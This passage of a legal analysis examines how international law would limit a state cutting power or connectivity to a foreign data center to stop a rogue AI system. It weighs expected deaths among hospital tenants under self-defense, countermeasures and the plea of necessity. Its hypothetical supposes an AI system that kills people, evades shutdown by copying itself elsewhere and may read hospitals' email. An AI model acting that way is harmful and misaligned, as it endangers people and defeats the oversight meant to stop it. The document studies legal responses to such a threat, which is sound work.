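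Reports written after an outage do not establish how much harm it caused. Haranas names hospitals and courts among the users affected in London but gives no details, and the Reuters report carried by KSL mentions NHS England only because it appeared on Downdetector. The bank ING Germany had trouble with its website and app the same day but said it saw no sign of a connection to an outside provider. Attributing every fault that morning to Google would have overstated the harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) similarly notes that no public information establishes whether the Gulf data centers that drones struck in March 2026 supported military operations.

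Regulators have started by overseeing the technology companies that banks depend on. In July 2026, Britain placed Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle under direct oversight as critical suppliers to its financial sector, and the European Union had designated 19 technology companies on similar grounds the year before. A government may therefore find it easier to learn which banks depend on a data center than which hospitals do.

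### Which figures in the example could rest on evidence

Past outages could give V a rough idea of how long other users would be without the site. Services were down for about 8 hours in London and 15 in the Netherlands, but the operator wanted to restore them quickly, so V would have to add the time it meant to keep the power off. If it had a few days, V could also ask hospitals in H and T which of their systems depend on the site and whether they had ever tested a standby.

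The death estimates would still be guesses. If the hospitals that depend on the site treat 20,000 patients during the outage, 60 expected deaths would mean 3 additional deaths per 1,000 patients, and 20 would mean 1 per 1,000. None of the studies above measured such a rate for a data center failure. V's experts could reasonably expect a power cut to do more harm than a loss of connectivity, because machines and storage need time to recover after losing power. But they could not show that it would cause three times as many deaths, and the true figure for a power cut might be 5 or 500.

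V would have better grounds for expecting no deaths if it worked through the provider, because only the 500 accelerator servers would stop. Even that estimate would be wrong if a hospital relied on another product that the AI system's developer ran on the same servers. The 70%, 90% and 95% chances of stopping the AI system would need different evidence, such as shutdown drills, because no AI system was trying to keep itself running in any of these outages.

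## Self-defense: last resort, and no more force than the defense needs

A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defense without waiting for the UN Security Council to authorize it. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes this right, and customary law adds two limits, necessity and proportionality. V, the acting state, loses the protection of self-defense if it had a workable alternative to force or used more force than the defense needed, so its estimates of 20 or 60 deaths among other users matter under both limits.

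Suppose that the AI system in host state H has shut down hospitals and power plants in V and that ten people have died. This harm would amount to an armed attack if another state had caused it. V's case for self-defense would be much weaker if the system were merely dangerous. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen conclude that a rival state's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack.

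### How the International Court of Justice applies the two limits

In its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice said that self-defense justifies only measures that are "proportional to the armed attack and necessary to respond to it". The Court added in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that both conditions apply whatever means of force a state uses. They therefore apply to hacking a power supply as well as bombing one, provided that the hacking amounts to force.

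Necessity makes force a last resort. O'Meara (2025) writes in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that the alternatives must be unavailable or unlikely to stop the attack on their own. They include diplomacy, police work and technical defenses, such as repairing the flaw that let the attacker in. Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that V need not try them all first if V could reasonably expect them to fail.

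Necessity also restricts the target. O'Meara argues that a state must direct its force at the source of the armed attack, and only at military targets connected with it. A weapon that nobody can aim, such as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, would normally not meet this requirement.

Proportionality limits the defensive operation as a whole. The International Court of Justice (2003) applied both necessity and proportionality in a dispute over Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit a tanker sailing under the US flag. The following April, a mine damaged the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors. The United States blamed Iran and attacked its platforms after each incident. The Court found that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident, and that the attacks on the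 platforms were unnecessary in any case.

Two facts counted against the United States on necessity. It had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. Its forces had also attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity", without identifying it beforehand as a military target. The Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and refused the United States the discretion it sought in judging its own security needs. A sincere belief among V's officials that force was necessary would therefore not be enough. V would have a stronger case if, before using force, it had traced the AI system to the site and asked H to stop it.

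The Court thought that the 1987 attack might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. The 1988 attacks could not have been, because they were part of a larger operation in which US forces also destroyed two Iranian frigates. Since the mine had sunk no ship and killed nobody, the Court considered both the whole operation and the destruction of the platforms alone excessive. If V disabled ten data centers in one campaign, judges would likewise consider the combined harm. The law of armed conflict, where it applies, sets separate limits on each attack.

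A response can also last too long. Roscini recounts that in the Nicaragua case, the Court found US measures disproportionate partly because they continued long after any armed attack by Nicaragua could reasonably be presumed. If V cut the site's power, it would have to let the other tenants reconnect once technicians had isolated the AI system's 500 servers.

### Whether cutting power or connectivity is force

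V does not need self-defense to justify a measure that falls short of force, but it still needs some other legal ground for acting in H without consent. V also has to consider such a measure as an alternative before using force.

Governments decide whether a cyber operation counts as force mainly by its consequences. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) compared official positions and found wide agreement that an operation is force if it causes substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects. Australia includes indirect consequences that a state could reasonably expect. By that standard, V's power cut would be force even if it broke nothing in the building, because V expects it to kill 60 people. The United States refers to operations that "proximately result in death". V could hardly argue that patients' deaths in a distant hospital are too remote to meet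 that test, because it estimated those deaths in its own plans.

Cutting connectivity is harder to classify because it leaves the machines running. Schmitt and Pakkam think governments would be unlikely to treat a temporary loss of service as force if it caused only inconvenience. Most states consider an armed attack graver than an ordinary use of force. France holds that a loss of function may fall short of an armed attack when its effects are limited or reversible, while Singapore would treat a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure as an armed attack. V's measure might last only hours, but 20 expected deaths are far more than an inconvenience.

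V also has to be consistent. If it calls the outages in its own hospitals an armed attack, it will have trouble persuading H and T that the outages it causes in their hospitals do not even amount to a use of force.

Stopping the AI system's servers through the provider is very unlikely to count as force, since V expects no deaths or damage. Corn and Jensen think that the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the threshold for force, including many that disrupt a service or deny access to it.

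### The source of an attack that nobody directs

If a government or a criminal group is using the AI system to attack V, lawyers can identify the attacker in the usual way. Identifying the attacker is harder when the system acts without anyone's instructions. O'Meara requires V to attribute the attack to a state or a non-state actor, and if V cannot, necessity rules out force. An AI system is not a state, and the non-state actors in O'Meara's examples are hackers, terrorist groups and companies.

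H could add that an armed attack requires intent to attack. In the oil platforms case, the International Court of Justice discounted several incidents because there was no evidence that anyone had aimed the mines or the missile specifically at the United States. On this argument, deaths caused by an AI system that nobody directed might be a disaster, like a dam failure, and give V no right to use force in H.

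V can reply that the text of Article 51 refers to an armed attack without specifying who must carry it out. The United States, Germany and Denmark are among the governments that accept self-defense against non-state actors, according to Schmitt and Pakkam, while Brazil and the African Union's members require a link to a state. If the purpose of self-defense is to halt an attack, V can argue that the attack's source is wherever force would halt it, in this case the machines running the system. But governments accepted self-defense against non-state actors with armed groups in mind, and those groups have members and leaders. V would be asking them to also accept self-defense where there is no human attacker.

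Even governments that accept the argument might not let V act in H. The United States would allow force in another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to end the threat, but France has rejected this doctrine for cyber operations. Under the doctrine, V would have to give H a chance to act first, but could consider H unable if H lacked the legal power to order a shutdown.

The definition of the source also affects what V may hit. Roscini explains that a response to a non-state attacker must leave the host state's infrastructure alone unless the attacker uses it too. V could argue that the AI system uses the site's power supply. H could answer that every attacker uses electricity, so the exception would make any power station a target. Even if V is right, the hospitals are not part of the source, and harm to their patients is still collateral.

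### Three ways to measure proportionality

Lawyers disagree about what a defensive response must be proportionate to. Some say it is the attack the state suffered. Roscini finds some support for this in the Oil Platforms judgment, where the Court compared the destruction of two frigates with the damage to one warship.

Most scholars, including Roscini, judge proportionality by comparing the response with its defensive aim. On this view, a state may use as much force as it needs to stop the attack, even if that is more than the attacker used. Otherwise it might have to give up the only defense that would work. Roberto Ago, who reported to the International Law Commission on state responsibility, argued that a state facing a series of attacks could end them with one much larger action. But if the aim alone sets the limit, proportionality adds little to necessity. The legal scholar David Kretzmer,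 whom Roscini cites, accepts this and treats proportionality as a question of whether the force was necessary.

O'Meara also starts from the defensive aim, but adds a limit on harm to civilians, other states and the wider international community. Under that limit, a response can be excessive even if nothing gentler would stop the attack. The nuclear weapons opinion gives this approach some support, because the International Court of Justice required states to consider environmental damage when judging what is necessary and proportionate. If environmental damage counts, harm to patients in another country presumably should too.

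The three views can lead to different results. Suppose that only a power cut could stop the AI system, and that the cut has a 95% chance of working and would cause 60 expected deaths among other users. The system has killed ten people in V. If it keeps running, it will kill 500 more in one case and 50 more in another. The power cut would prevent 475 deaths on average in the first case and 47.5 in the second.

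| What V compares the power cut with | If 500 more would die | If 50 more would die |
|---|---|---|
| The attack suffered | Excessive: 60 deaths against 10 | Excessive: 60 deaths against 10 |
| The defensive aim | Permitted, since nothing less would work | Permitted, since nothing less would work |
| The defensive aim, with harm to others added | Probably permitted: 60 deaths to prevent 475 | Probably excessive: 60 deaths to prevent 47.5 |

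Besides deaths, judges would consider how long the response lasted, how far it reached, what it hit and what other damage it did.

The views differ most when V has no harmless way to stop an attack. If only the aim counts, the number of patients who die in H or T makes no difference as long as nothing less would stop the attack. Under O'Meara's approach, V might have to accept some deaths of its own people because defending them would kill too many others. V could object that this rewards an attacker for sheltering among hospitals, but O'Meara's approach is easier to defend because neither country's patients attacked V.

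### When V does not know who the tenants are

Applying O'Meara's limit requires estimating the harm, which is impossible for some cyber weapons. Malicious software may spread from a military network to civilian ones, and its indirect effects can be worse than its direct ones. O'Meara concludes that if nobody can quantify the possible harm to civilians, a state might be unable to comply with proportionality. The law of self-defense would then prohibit using that weapon in those circumstances, whatever the defender's aim.

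The same reasoning could apply to a data center. V has no full list of the hospitals that depend on the site, so it may be unable to say whether a power cut would kill 5 people or 500. O'Meara's conclusion could then bar the power cut, even though V knows exactly which building would lose power.

The nuclear weapons opinion supports the opposite view. Some states argued that the risk of escalation made a proportionate nuclear response impossible. The International Court of Justice declined to quantify that risk and treated it as a further consideration for any state contemplating such a response. If the risk of nuclear escalation does not rule out proportionality in advance, an incomplete list of tenants should not either. But the Court was giving a general opinion on a type of weapon, whereas judges reviewing a particular power cut would want to know what V had expected to happen.

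The two positions are compatible if V tests proportionality across the whole range of its estimate. If the AI system would otherwise kill 10,000 people, a power cut might be proportionate even if it killed 500, and the missing list would not change the result. If the system would kill 100 people, a power cut might be proportionate if it killed 5 but not if it killed 500. In that case V could not show that it had complied, and O'Meara's bar would apply.

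Harm that nobody could estimate also differs from harm that V did not try to estimate. Even the makers of self-spreading software may be unable to predict where it will go, but with a data center, V can at least ask the provider and the hospitals. If V had time to ask and did not, it should not be able to rely on its ignorance. If it had only minutes, it could use a cautious estimate, but could not assume there were no unknown tenants.

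### Harm in a state that did nothing wrong

Roscini and O'Meara both count harm to third states when they assess proportionality. V must therefore count harm to patients in T. O'Meara also mentions other states' public systems, which would include G's registry. But counting the harm to T's patients does not settle whether V had any right, as against T, to cut off T's hospitals.

Paddeu explains that self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter is an exception to the ban on force. Article 21 of the ILC Articles covers other obligations that a state might breach while defending itself, such as duties under a trade treaty. Under Article 21, an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defense taken in conformity with the Charter.

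The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) explains that Article 21 mainly excuses a defending state's conduct toward the state that attacked it. The Commission left open how self-defense affects third states. It also said that some obligations, including those under humanitarian law, still bind a state acting in self-defense.

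V could argue that its duties to T must give way. Proportionality already takes T's patients into account, and V could seldom defend itself if every harmed outsider could veto the response. Roscini cites the view that a defensive operation may even extend into neutral territory if necessary and proportionate to stop the attack. T would answer that an attacking state loses protection because of its own conduct, whereas T has attacked nobody. Since the Commission did not decide between these positions, V would take a legal risk by relying on Article 21 against T. It would be safer to ask for T's consent, or at least to warn T's hospitals so that they could copy or print essential records before the outage.

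H may be in a similar position. If no state is responsible for what the AI system did, there is no attacking state against which Article 21 clearly excuses V. H has lawfully allowed a commercial data center to operate on its territory. H may still have breached a duty if it knew that the site was causing serious harm abroad and failed to take reasonable steps, but that failure would not by itself mean that H had committed an armed attack.

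### V's three options

Suppose that V persuades other governments that it has suffered an armed attack, that the danger is real and that the AI system's machines are the source. V's least harmful option is to work through the provider, which has a 70% chance of success and is expected to kill nobody. If the provider or H agrees, V needs no right of self-defense. Given those odds, V can hardly argue that this option is unlikely to work, so a broad measure would not yet be a last resort.

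If the provider failed, V could still cut the site's connectivity. The provider would fail 30% of the time, so the expected deaths under this plan are 30% of 20, or 6. If the two measures succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 97%. If cutting connectivity would work in every case where the provider succeeds, the combined chance is 90%. Cutting the power at once has a 95% chance of working, with 60 expected deaths.

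The plan assumes that V has time for a second attempt. If the AI system could detect the provider's attempt and copy itself elsewhere before V disconnected the site, V might have only one chance. V could then argue that working through the provider was inadequate, but would need evidence of how quickly the system could react.

Cutting the power is the hardest option to justify, because it triples the expected deaths for only a slightly better chance of success than cutting connectivity. Roscini quotes the view that a defending state may not use its more destructive weapons if lesser ones would achieve its defensive aim. A measure with a 90% chance of success would usually be good enough. V would have a better case for cutting the power if disconnection could not stop the harm, for example because the system was damaging other tenants' machines inside the building. Even then, V would have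 to explain why technicians could not shut down only the 500 servers.

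## Countermeasures and the plea of necessity: limits on action short of force

V cannot rely on self-defense if the AI system's harm falls short of an armed attack, or if other governments will not treat a system that nobody directs as an attacker. Suppose the provider refuses to cooperate, so V's technicians break into its control plane without H's consent and stop the 500 accelerator servers themselves. The intrusion is unlikely to count as force, but many governments would call it a breach of H's sovereignty. Two doctrines in the ILC Articles might excuse it: countermeasures, which require wrongdoing by H, and the plea of necessity, which does not but sets a stricter limit on harm to other states.

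V needs neither doctrine for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. It could impose an embargo on H, withdraw voluntary aid or restrict diplomatic contacts. Chatham House (2024), a research institute in London, notes that many of the responses open to states do not breach international law. But these measures only put pressure on H, and the AI system would keep running until H gave in.

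### Finding a breach by the host state

V can take countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation owed to V. The AI system is not a state, so V would have to find a breach by H. The most likely breach is a failure of due diligence, the duty of a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, warn that governments dispute whether this duty applies to cyber operations. Germany accepts that it does, while Israel has rejected that view. Even where the duty applies, H does not breach it if H lacks the means to stop the system, and H need not accept V's offer of help.

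A state generally cannot excuse a breach by pointing to gaps in its own law, so H would have a weak answer if it said that its law gave it no power to order a shutdown. H would have a better answer if it had tried to find the AI system's machines and failed. V would then have no right to take countermeasures, however many people the system was killing.

V also bears the risk of being wrong about H. The International Law Commission (2001) writes in its commentary that a state acting on its own assessment of a breach "does so at its own risk". If a court later found that H had done all it could, V's intrusion would itself be wrongful. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a state also may not take a countermeasure against a breach that has not yet happened.

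Articles 49 to 53 add further conditions:

| Article | Requirement | What it means for V |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Act only against the responsible state, only to make it comply, and reversibly where possible | Stop the servers without wiping disks or damaging equipment |
| 50 | Respect the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms (rules that allow no exceptions) | Avoid any measure likely to kill patients |
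| 51 | Keep the measure commensurate with the injury suffered | Weigh the measure against the harm that H's breach has done to V |
| 52 | Demand compliance first, then give notice and offer to negotiate | Ask H to stop the system; in an emergency V may skip the notice and the offer, but not the demand |
| 53 | End the measure once the responsible state has complied | Give up control of the servers once H has stopped the system and made good the harm it owes V for |

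Article 49 makes it difficult to justify any measure that stops the AI system directly, because a countermeasure is usually meant to put pressure on a state, as when a government freezes another state's assets until it complies. V's technicians would instead be doing what H was obliged to do. Arimatsu and Schmitt nevertheless accept that countermeasures can include hacking back into another state's territory, and V could argue that the intrusion achieves what H owed it. On a strict reading of Article 49, V would be safer freezing H's assets, although that might take far too long.

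### How tribunals have judged what is commensurate

The Air Services arbitration of 1978 arose from a plan by the American airline Pan Am to fly passengers from the US West Coast to Paris, moving them to a smaller plane in London. France refused to allow this, and the United States moved to suspend all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal upheld the American response, although it was harsher than the French refusal. It considered the importance of the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries.

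The Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, quotes the tribunal's admission that it could make only "a very approximative appreciation". One arbitrator accepted the test but seriously doubted that the American measures met it.

The International Court of Justice was less lenient in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later abandoned the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The Court held that Hungary had broken the treaty without justification, but found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource, deprived Hungary of its fair share, and caused continuing damage to the ecology along the river. The Court judged proportionality by the kind of right Hungary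 had lost, without adding up each side's losses.

Unlike states that share an international river, states whose people use a data center have no common legal right to its machines. H could still cite the case to argue that its own breach did not entitle V to take over a whole site on which H's hospitals depend. In 2007, a tribunal hearing a claim against Mexico found that the disputed tax was not a proportionate countermeasure against the United States, because Mexico could have pursued its aim without weakening the protection it owed to investors. By the same reasoning, V could hardly justify disconnecting every tenant if it could achieve its aim by stopping 500 servers.

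Countermeasures also differ from self-defense in that they are judged against the injury suffered, whereas most scholars judge self-defense against its defensive aim. Rule 23 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by an international group of experts on how the law applies to cyber operations, likewise requires a countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury. Arimatsu and Schmitt accept the awkward result that a state may have to forgo a response that would end a hostile operation, because the response would do too much harm compared with the harm the state is suffering. Suppose that H's inaction has caused V one day of delayed tax payments. Stopping the AI system's servers for a day would probably be commensurate, but disconnecting every business at the site for a week would not, even if nothing less would work.

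### A duty to a third state, or only a loss

A countermeasure against H excuses V only in relation to H. If the same act breaches a duty that V owes to T, T can hold V responsible. The International Law Commission distinguishes such a breach from incidental loss. If a state suspends another's transit rights, traders from third states may suffer, but those states cannot complain unless they had their own right to the transit. Incidental loss can even include companies going bankrupt when a state suspends a trade agreement as a countermeasure.

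An arbitral tribunal made a similar distinction in 1930 in the Cysne case, which concerned a Portuguese ship that Germany had sunk in the First World War while Portugal was still neutral. The tribunal accepted that a lawful reprisal may affect an innocent state's nationals as "an indirect and unintentional consequence". But Germany had acted directly against a Portuguese ship, and its dispute with another country did not excuse that.

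Rule 25 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* forbids cyber countermeasures that violate obligations owed to third states. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) gives the example of a state that shuts down foreign infrastructure on which a larger region depends for its communications. The shutdown may be lawful toward the wrongdoing state and still breach an obligation to that state's neighbors.

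Suppose the hospitals have switched to working standby systems, so V can cut connectivity at the site in H for six hours without expecting any deaths. During that time, the bank in T cannot process payments, and officials in G cannot open their registry. V has probably promised T nothing about the bank's access to servers in H, so the delayed payments look like the lost business in the Commission's example. T could answer that V has breached T's sovereignty by disabling a service on T's territory. Governments have not settled whether a temporary loss of function breaches sovereignty.

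G could make a different argument, that V breached its sovereignty. Some governments, including Switzerland, regard interference with inherently governmental functions as a possible breach, and keeping an official registry may be such a function. V could reply that sovereignty protects a state's own territory and that the machines are in H. But if G is right, H's wrongdoing does not excuse V's conduct toward G, even though G has lost no more than the bank has.

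If the hospitals had no standby systems and patients died in T, T would have a much stronger claim, because governments that accept that sovereignty is a rule agree most readily that it is violated when there is injury or damage. Incidental losses matter even when T has no claim of its own, because the Commission's commentary on Article 51 allows a tribunal to consider the position of other affected states when it judges proportionality. The bank's losses could therefore help H show that V's response was excessive.

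### When a state may plead necessity

The plea of necessity does not depend on anyone's wrongdoing. A flood or an oil spill can create the danger as easily as a hostile government, so V would not have to show who, if anyone, was directing the AI system. It could also use the plea against T and G, which have done nothing wrong. In exchange, Article 25 imposes four conditions:

- V's act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
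- It does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which V owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation does not itself exclude the plea.
- V has not contributed to the situation.

In its commentary on Article 25, the Commission includes the case of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn what remained. The British government gave no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of every other method. No state protested. The case illustrates last resort well but is a poor guide to collateral harm, because no other country depended on the wreck for essential services such as hospital care.

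Courts take "only way" literally. Hungary also pleaded necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams endangered its environment. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea, partly because it was not convinced that Hungary's only option was to abandon the project. A state cannot rely on the plea if it has a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Cooperation with other states counts as an alternative. Before breaking into the control plane, V would therefore have to consider asking for help from H, and perhaps from the country where the provider has its headquarters. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that a state must accept such help if it would work. A minority thought that the state had to consider only its own capabilities.

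Arimatsu and Schmitt infer a further limit from the wording. If several measures would work about equally well, the state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states. They do not require certainty of success, and they judge the choice by what a reasonable state would do in the same circumstances. Cutting the site's power has a 95% chance of working and cutting its connectivity has a 90% chance. Those chances are close enough that V could not choose the more harmful power cut. It is much less clear whether 70% and 90% are "roughly equivalent".

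The condition about V's own contribution could be a serious obstacle if the AI system came from V. Hungary's plea also failed because the Court found that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation "by act or omission". The contribution has to be substantial. H could argue that V's government contributed substantially by funding the developer, or by letting the work continue when it knew of earlier escapes. A developer's mere presence in V should not be enough, since the plea would otherwise be useless to the few countries where companies build the most capable systems.

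### The same services on both sides

Governments have said little about which interests are essential. *Plea of necessity*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, collects their public statements, which deal with cyber operations in general. The newest statement in the collection is the Czech one, from February 2024.

| Government | Essential interests | The danger and the response | Limit on harm to other states |
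|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Electricity grid, water supply and banking system | Damage need not be physical; losing nearly the whole internet could be enough | No serious interference with their essential interests |
| France (2019) | "Vital" interests, without examples | The danger may fall short of an armed attack; the response must be peaceful | No serious harm to a vital interest |
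| Germany (2021) | Some critical infrastructure, and always citizens' protection from serious physical harm | The more important the interest, the less grave the danger has to be | Relies on the ILC Articles without discussing this limit |
| Norway (2021) | No examples | A state may disrupt an attack that uses infrastructure in a third country | Only obligations of "lesser weight or urgency" give way |
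| Czech Republic (2024) | No examples | A state may act before it knows the full damage | No serious impairment of their essential interests |

Norway comes closest to approving action against a data center abroad, but its example concerns an "internationally wrongful" operation, and an AI system that no state directs may not qualify as one. The Dutch and German statements are more useful to V because both governments would let a state act before anyone has established where the danger came from.

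V could probably show easily that its own hospitals and power plants are essential interests, but it could not then deny that the hospitals in H and T are essential too. A broader definition would also cover more of the tenants at the site. If V adopted the Dutch list because the AI system had disrupted its banks, T could use the same list to defend its bank. V could answer that one bank is not a banking system, which is a good answer unless T's other banks settle their payments through it. Under the German approach, T would not need to discuss infrastructure, because its patients' physical safety is essential in itself.

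Harm to an important tenant defeats the plea only if the impairment is serious. Six hours without connectivity might do little harm to a hospital with a tested standby system but kill patients in a hospital without one. Arimatsu and Schmitt would treat the impairment as serious when in doubt. V has no full list of the hospitals that depend on the site, so it would usually be in doubt about whether a broad measure would cause serious impairment, and the plea would usually fail.

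Lawyers also disagree about whether V may weigh the harm it causes against the harm it prevents. Arimatsu and Schmitt say V may not do so once another state's essential interest is seriously at risk, even if the danger to V is far greater. The Commission's commentary allows more weighing, because it interprets the condition as requiring that V's interest outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment. If a measure seriously disrupted one hospital in T but kept fifty running in V, the plea would fail under the first approach but might succeed under the second. The wording of Article 25 favors Arimatsu and Schmitt, since it forbids serious impairment without any exception for a greater danger.

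Schaller doubts that this condition is customary law. In the older disputes that the Commission cites, such as an Ottoman debt to Russia and Britain's destruction of the American ship *Caroline* in 1837, nobody balanced the two sides' essential interests. Schaller, citing the legal scholar Robert Sloane, traces the idea of balancing to domestic criminal law. V could use this history to argue that harm to T's hospitals does not bar the plea, but it would have to overcome the Danube judgment, in which the International Court of Justice listed the condition among those that "reflect customary international law". Schaller points out, though, that the Court cited no state practice to support its view of the plea as custom.

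### Abuse of the plea, and the case for keeping it

The Commission's example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by saying that necessity knows no law. Schaller thinks cyber incidents make abuse more likely, because they unfold quickly and officials often cannot tell who is behind them. A government could also invoke the *Tallinn Manual* experts' view that a state may act against a distant danger when its last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass. That argument would be tempting in an AI crisis, because any delay might give the system time to copy itself.

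The manual's wording may add to the risk. Article 25 begins with when a state may not plead necessity, whereas Rule 26 sets out when it "may act". Rule 26 also leaves two conditions to its commentary, the bar on impairing other states' essential interests and the bar on a state that contributed to the situation. An official who read only the rule would not learn that harm to T's hospitals could defeat the plea.

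Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that states have overlooked the plea of necessity and need it to fill gaps. Without it, a state might have no lawful response to a hostile operation of unknown origin, or to one by a group that no government controls. The state might then be tempted to call the incident an armed attack, which would allow it to use force. The argument is even stronger for an AI system that nobody directs, since there may never be a responsible state to find. But it gives much weaker support for disconnecting other users' servers than for stopping the system's own.

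Schaller does not propose abolishing the plea either, but wants states to agree on procedures for using it. The model is a 1969 convention on oil spills, drafted after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, which requires states to consult and notify those affected, keep their measures proportionate and settle disputes. Schaller suggests starting with a voluntary code of conduct. For a shared data center, such a code could name a contact in each country who can reach the hospitals that use the site. This contact would also help V find out whether its measure would seriously impair the hospitals.

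It is also unclear whether a more capable state could act for V, which may lack people able to break into a large provider's control plane. A helper should be free to join in if necessity makes V's act lawful, but may still be responsible for its own part if necessity only excuses V personally. States also disagree about whether one state may take countermeasures on another's behalf, with Estonia accepting the practice and France rejecting it. Experts have discussed these collective countermeasures for a third edition of the manual, an academic work rather than law, which was due for publication in 2027 (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

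### Why the plea does not usually excuse force

Most reasons for excluding force come from the structure of the law. The UN Charter already allows force in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, and a state that could also plead necessity would avoid the conditions on both. The Commission therefore explains in its commentary that Article 25 does not cover conduct already governed by the rules on force. Schaller adds that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, so no plea can release a state from it.

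Arimatsu and Schmitt dispute that last point. They think only the ban on aggression is peremptory, because states may lawfully use some force, for example with the host's consent. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree whether necessity can ever excuse force. Some would allow it in limited circumstances, since a state facing a grave danger that is not an armed attack might otherwise have no remedy. They were also thinking of operations that permanently disable a computer system without hurting anyone, which may count as force. Their opponents replied that using force against another state necessarily harms one of its essential interests, so the plea's own conditions would rule it out.

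For V, the disagreement matters mainly if it wants to disable the AI system's 500 servers permanently. A program that ruined them might count as force, even if it killed no one and did not affect other tenants. On the stricter view, V could not plead necessity for that program but might be able to for one that only stopped the servers. V also cannot use the plea to excuse a breach of the law of armed conflict, if that law applies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that those rules already account for emergencies and that states cannot plead necessity under them unless the rules expressly allow it.

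### What V could do without H's consent

The table covers a case in which the AI system is already endangering V's hospitals, V did not contribute to the danger, and V has asked H and the provider to stop the system but neither has done so.

| V's measure | As a countermeasure against H | Under the plea of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the control plane and stop the 500 servers | Yes, if H breached its duty and hacking back can count as a countermeasure | Probably, if no other state can get the servers stopped in time |
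| Cut connectivity for six hours after the hospitals switch to standby systems | Doubtful, because most tenants have no connection with H's breach | Possibly, if stopping the servers has failed and no other essential service is at serious risk |
| Cut connectivity, with 20 expected deaths | No, if it amounts to force; it may also violate human rights | Very unlikely, because it seriously impairs hospitals and may be force |
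| Cut power, with 60 expected deaths | No, because it amounts to force | No, on the general view that the plea cannot excuse force |

The second row applies only if V first identifies the hospitals, warns them and confirms that their standby systems work, all without alerting an AI system that might be reading their email. If V has no time for that, it cannot honestly use the figure of zero expected deaths, and the measure belongs in the third row.

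The plea covers only what is strictly necessary, so here too V would have to reconnect the site early if it isolated the AI system's servers in one hour instead of six. Even if the plea succeeded, V's dispute with the bank in T might continue, because Article 27 leaves open whether V must compensate the bank.

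## When the law of armed conflict applies: data centers as military targets

A state with a right to use force can still use it unlawfully. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and binds aggressor and defender alike. It allows attacks only on military targets, forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and requires precautions from both sides. If V, the acting state, bombed the site in host state H, the strike would have to satisfy these rules as well as the limits on self-defense.

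### When a single strike starts a conflict

An international armed conflict begins when one state uses armed force against another, even if neither declares war. On the usual view, one strike is enough. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this test to the Gulf in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states the same day. Iran struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain as well as US military facilities in the region. If it had struck only the US facilities, it might have argued that it was fighting only the United States. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran started an armed conflict with both the UAE and Bahrain.

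By the same reasoning, V would start an armed conflict with H if it bombed the site without H's consent. This would be true even if V said that its only enemy was the AI system, because the law recognizes only states and organized armed groups as parties to a conflict, and the building stands on H's territory. A remote power cut that killed 60 people would probably also start a conflict, although states have said little about how much harm a cyber operation must do to start one. Stopping the 500 accelerator servers for a few hours without damage probably would not. If H agreed to a measure, V and H would not be fighting each other, and human rights law would become the main limit on harm to H's patients.

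### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1 and 2, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. It expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

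Tom's Hardware reported that the strikes knocked out two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region, which was designed to survive the loss of one. Standard backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The outages disrupted services including banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics (Buzatu, 2026, *Bombing Clouds*). The UAE data centers were still not working normally on March 11.

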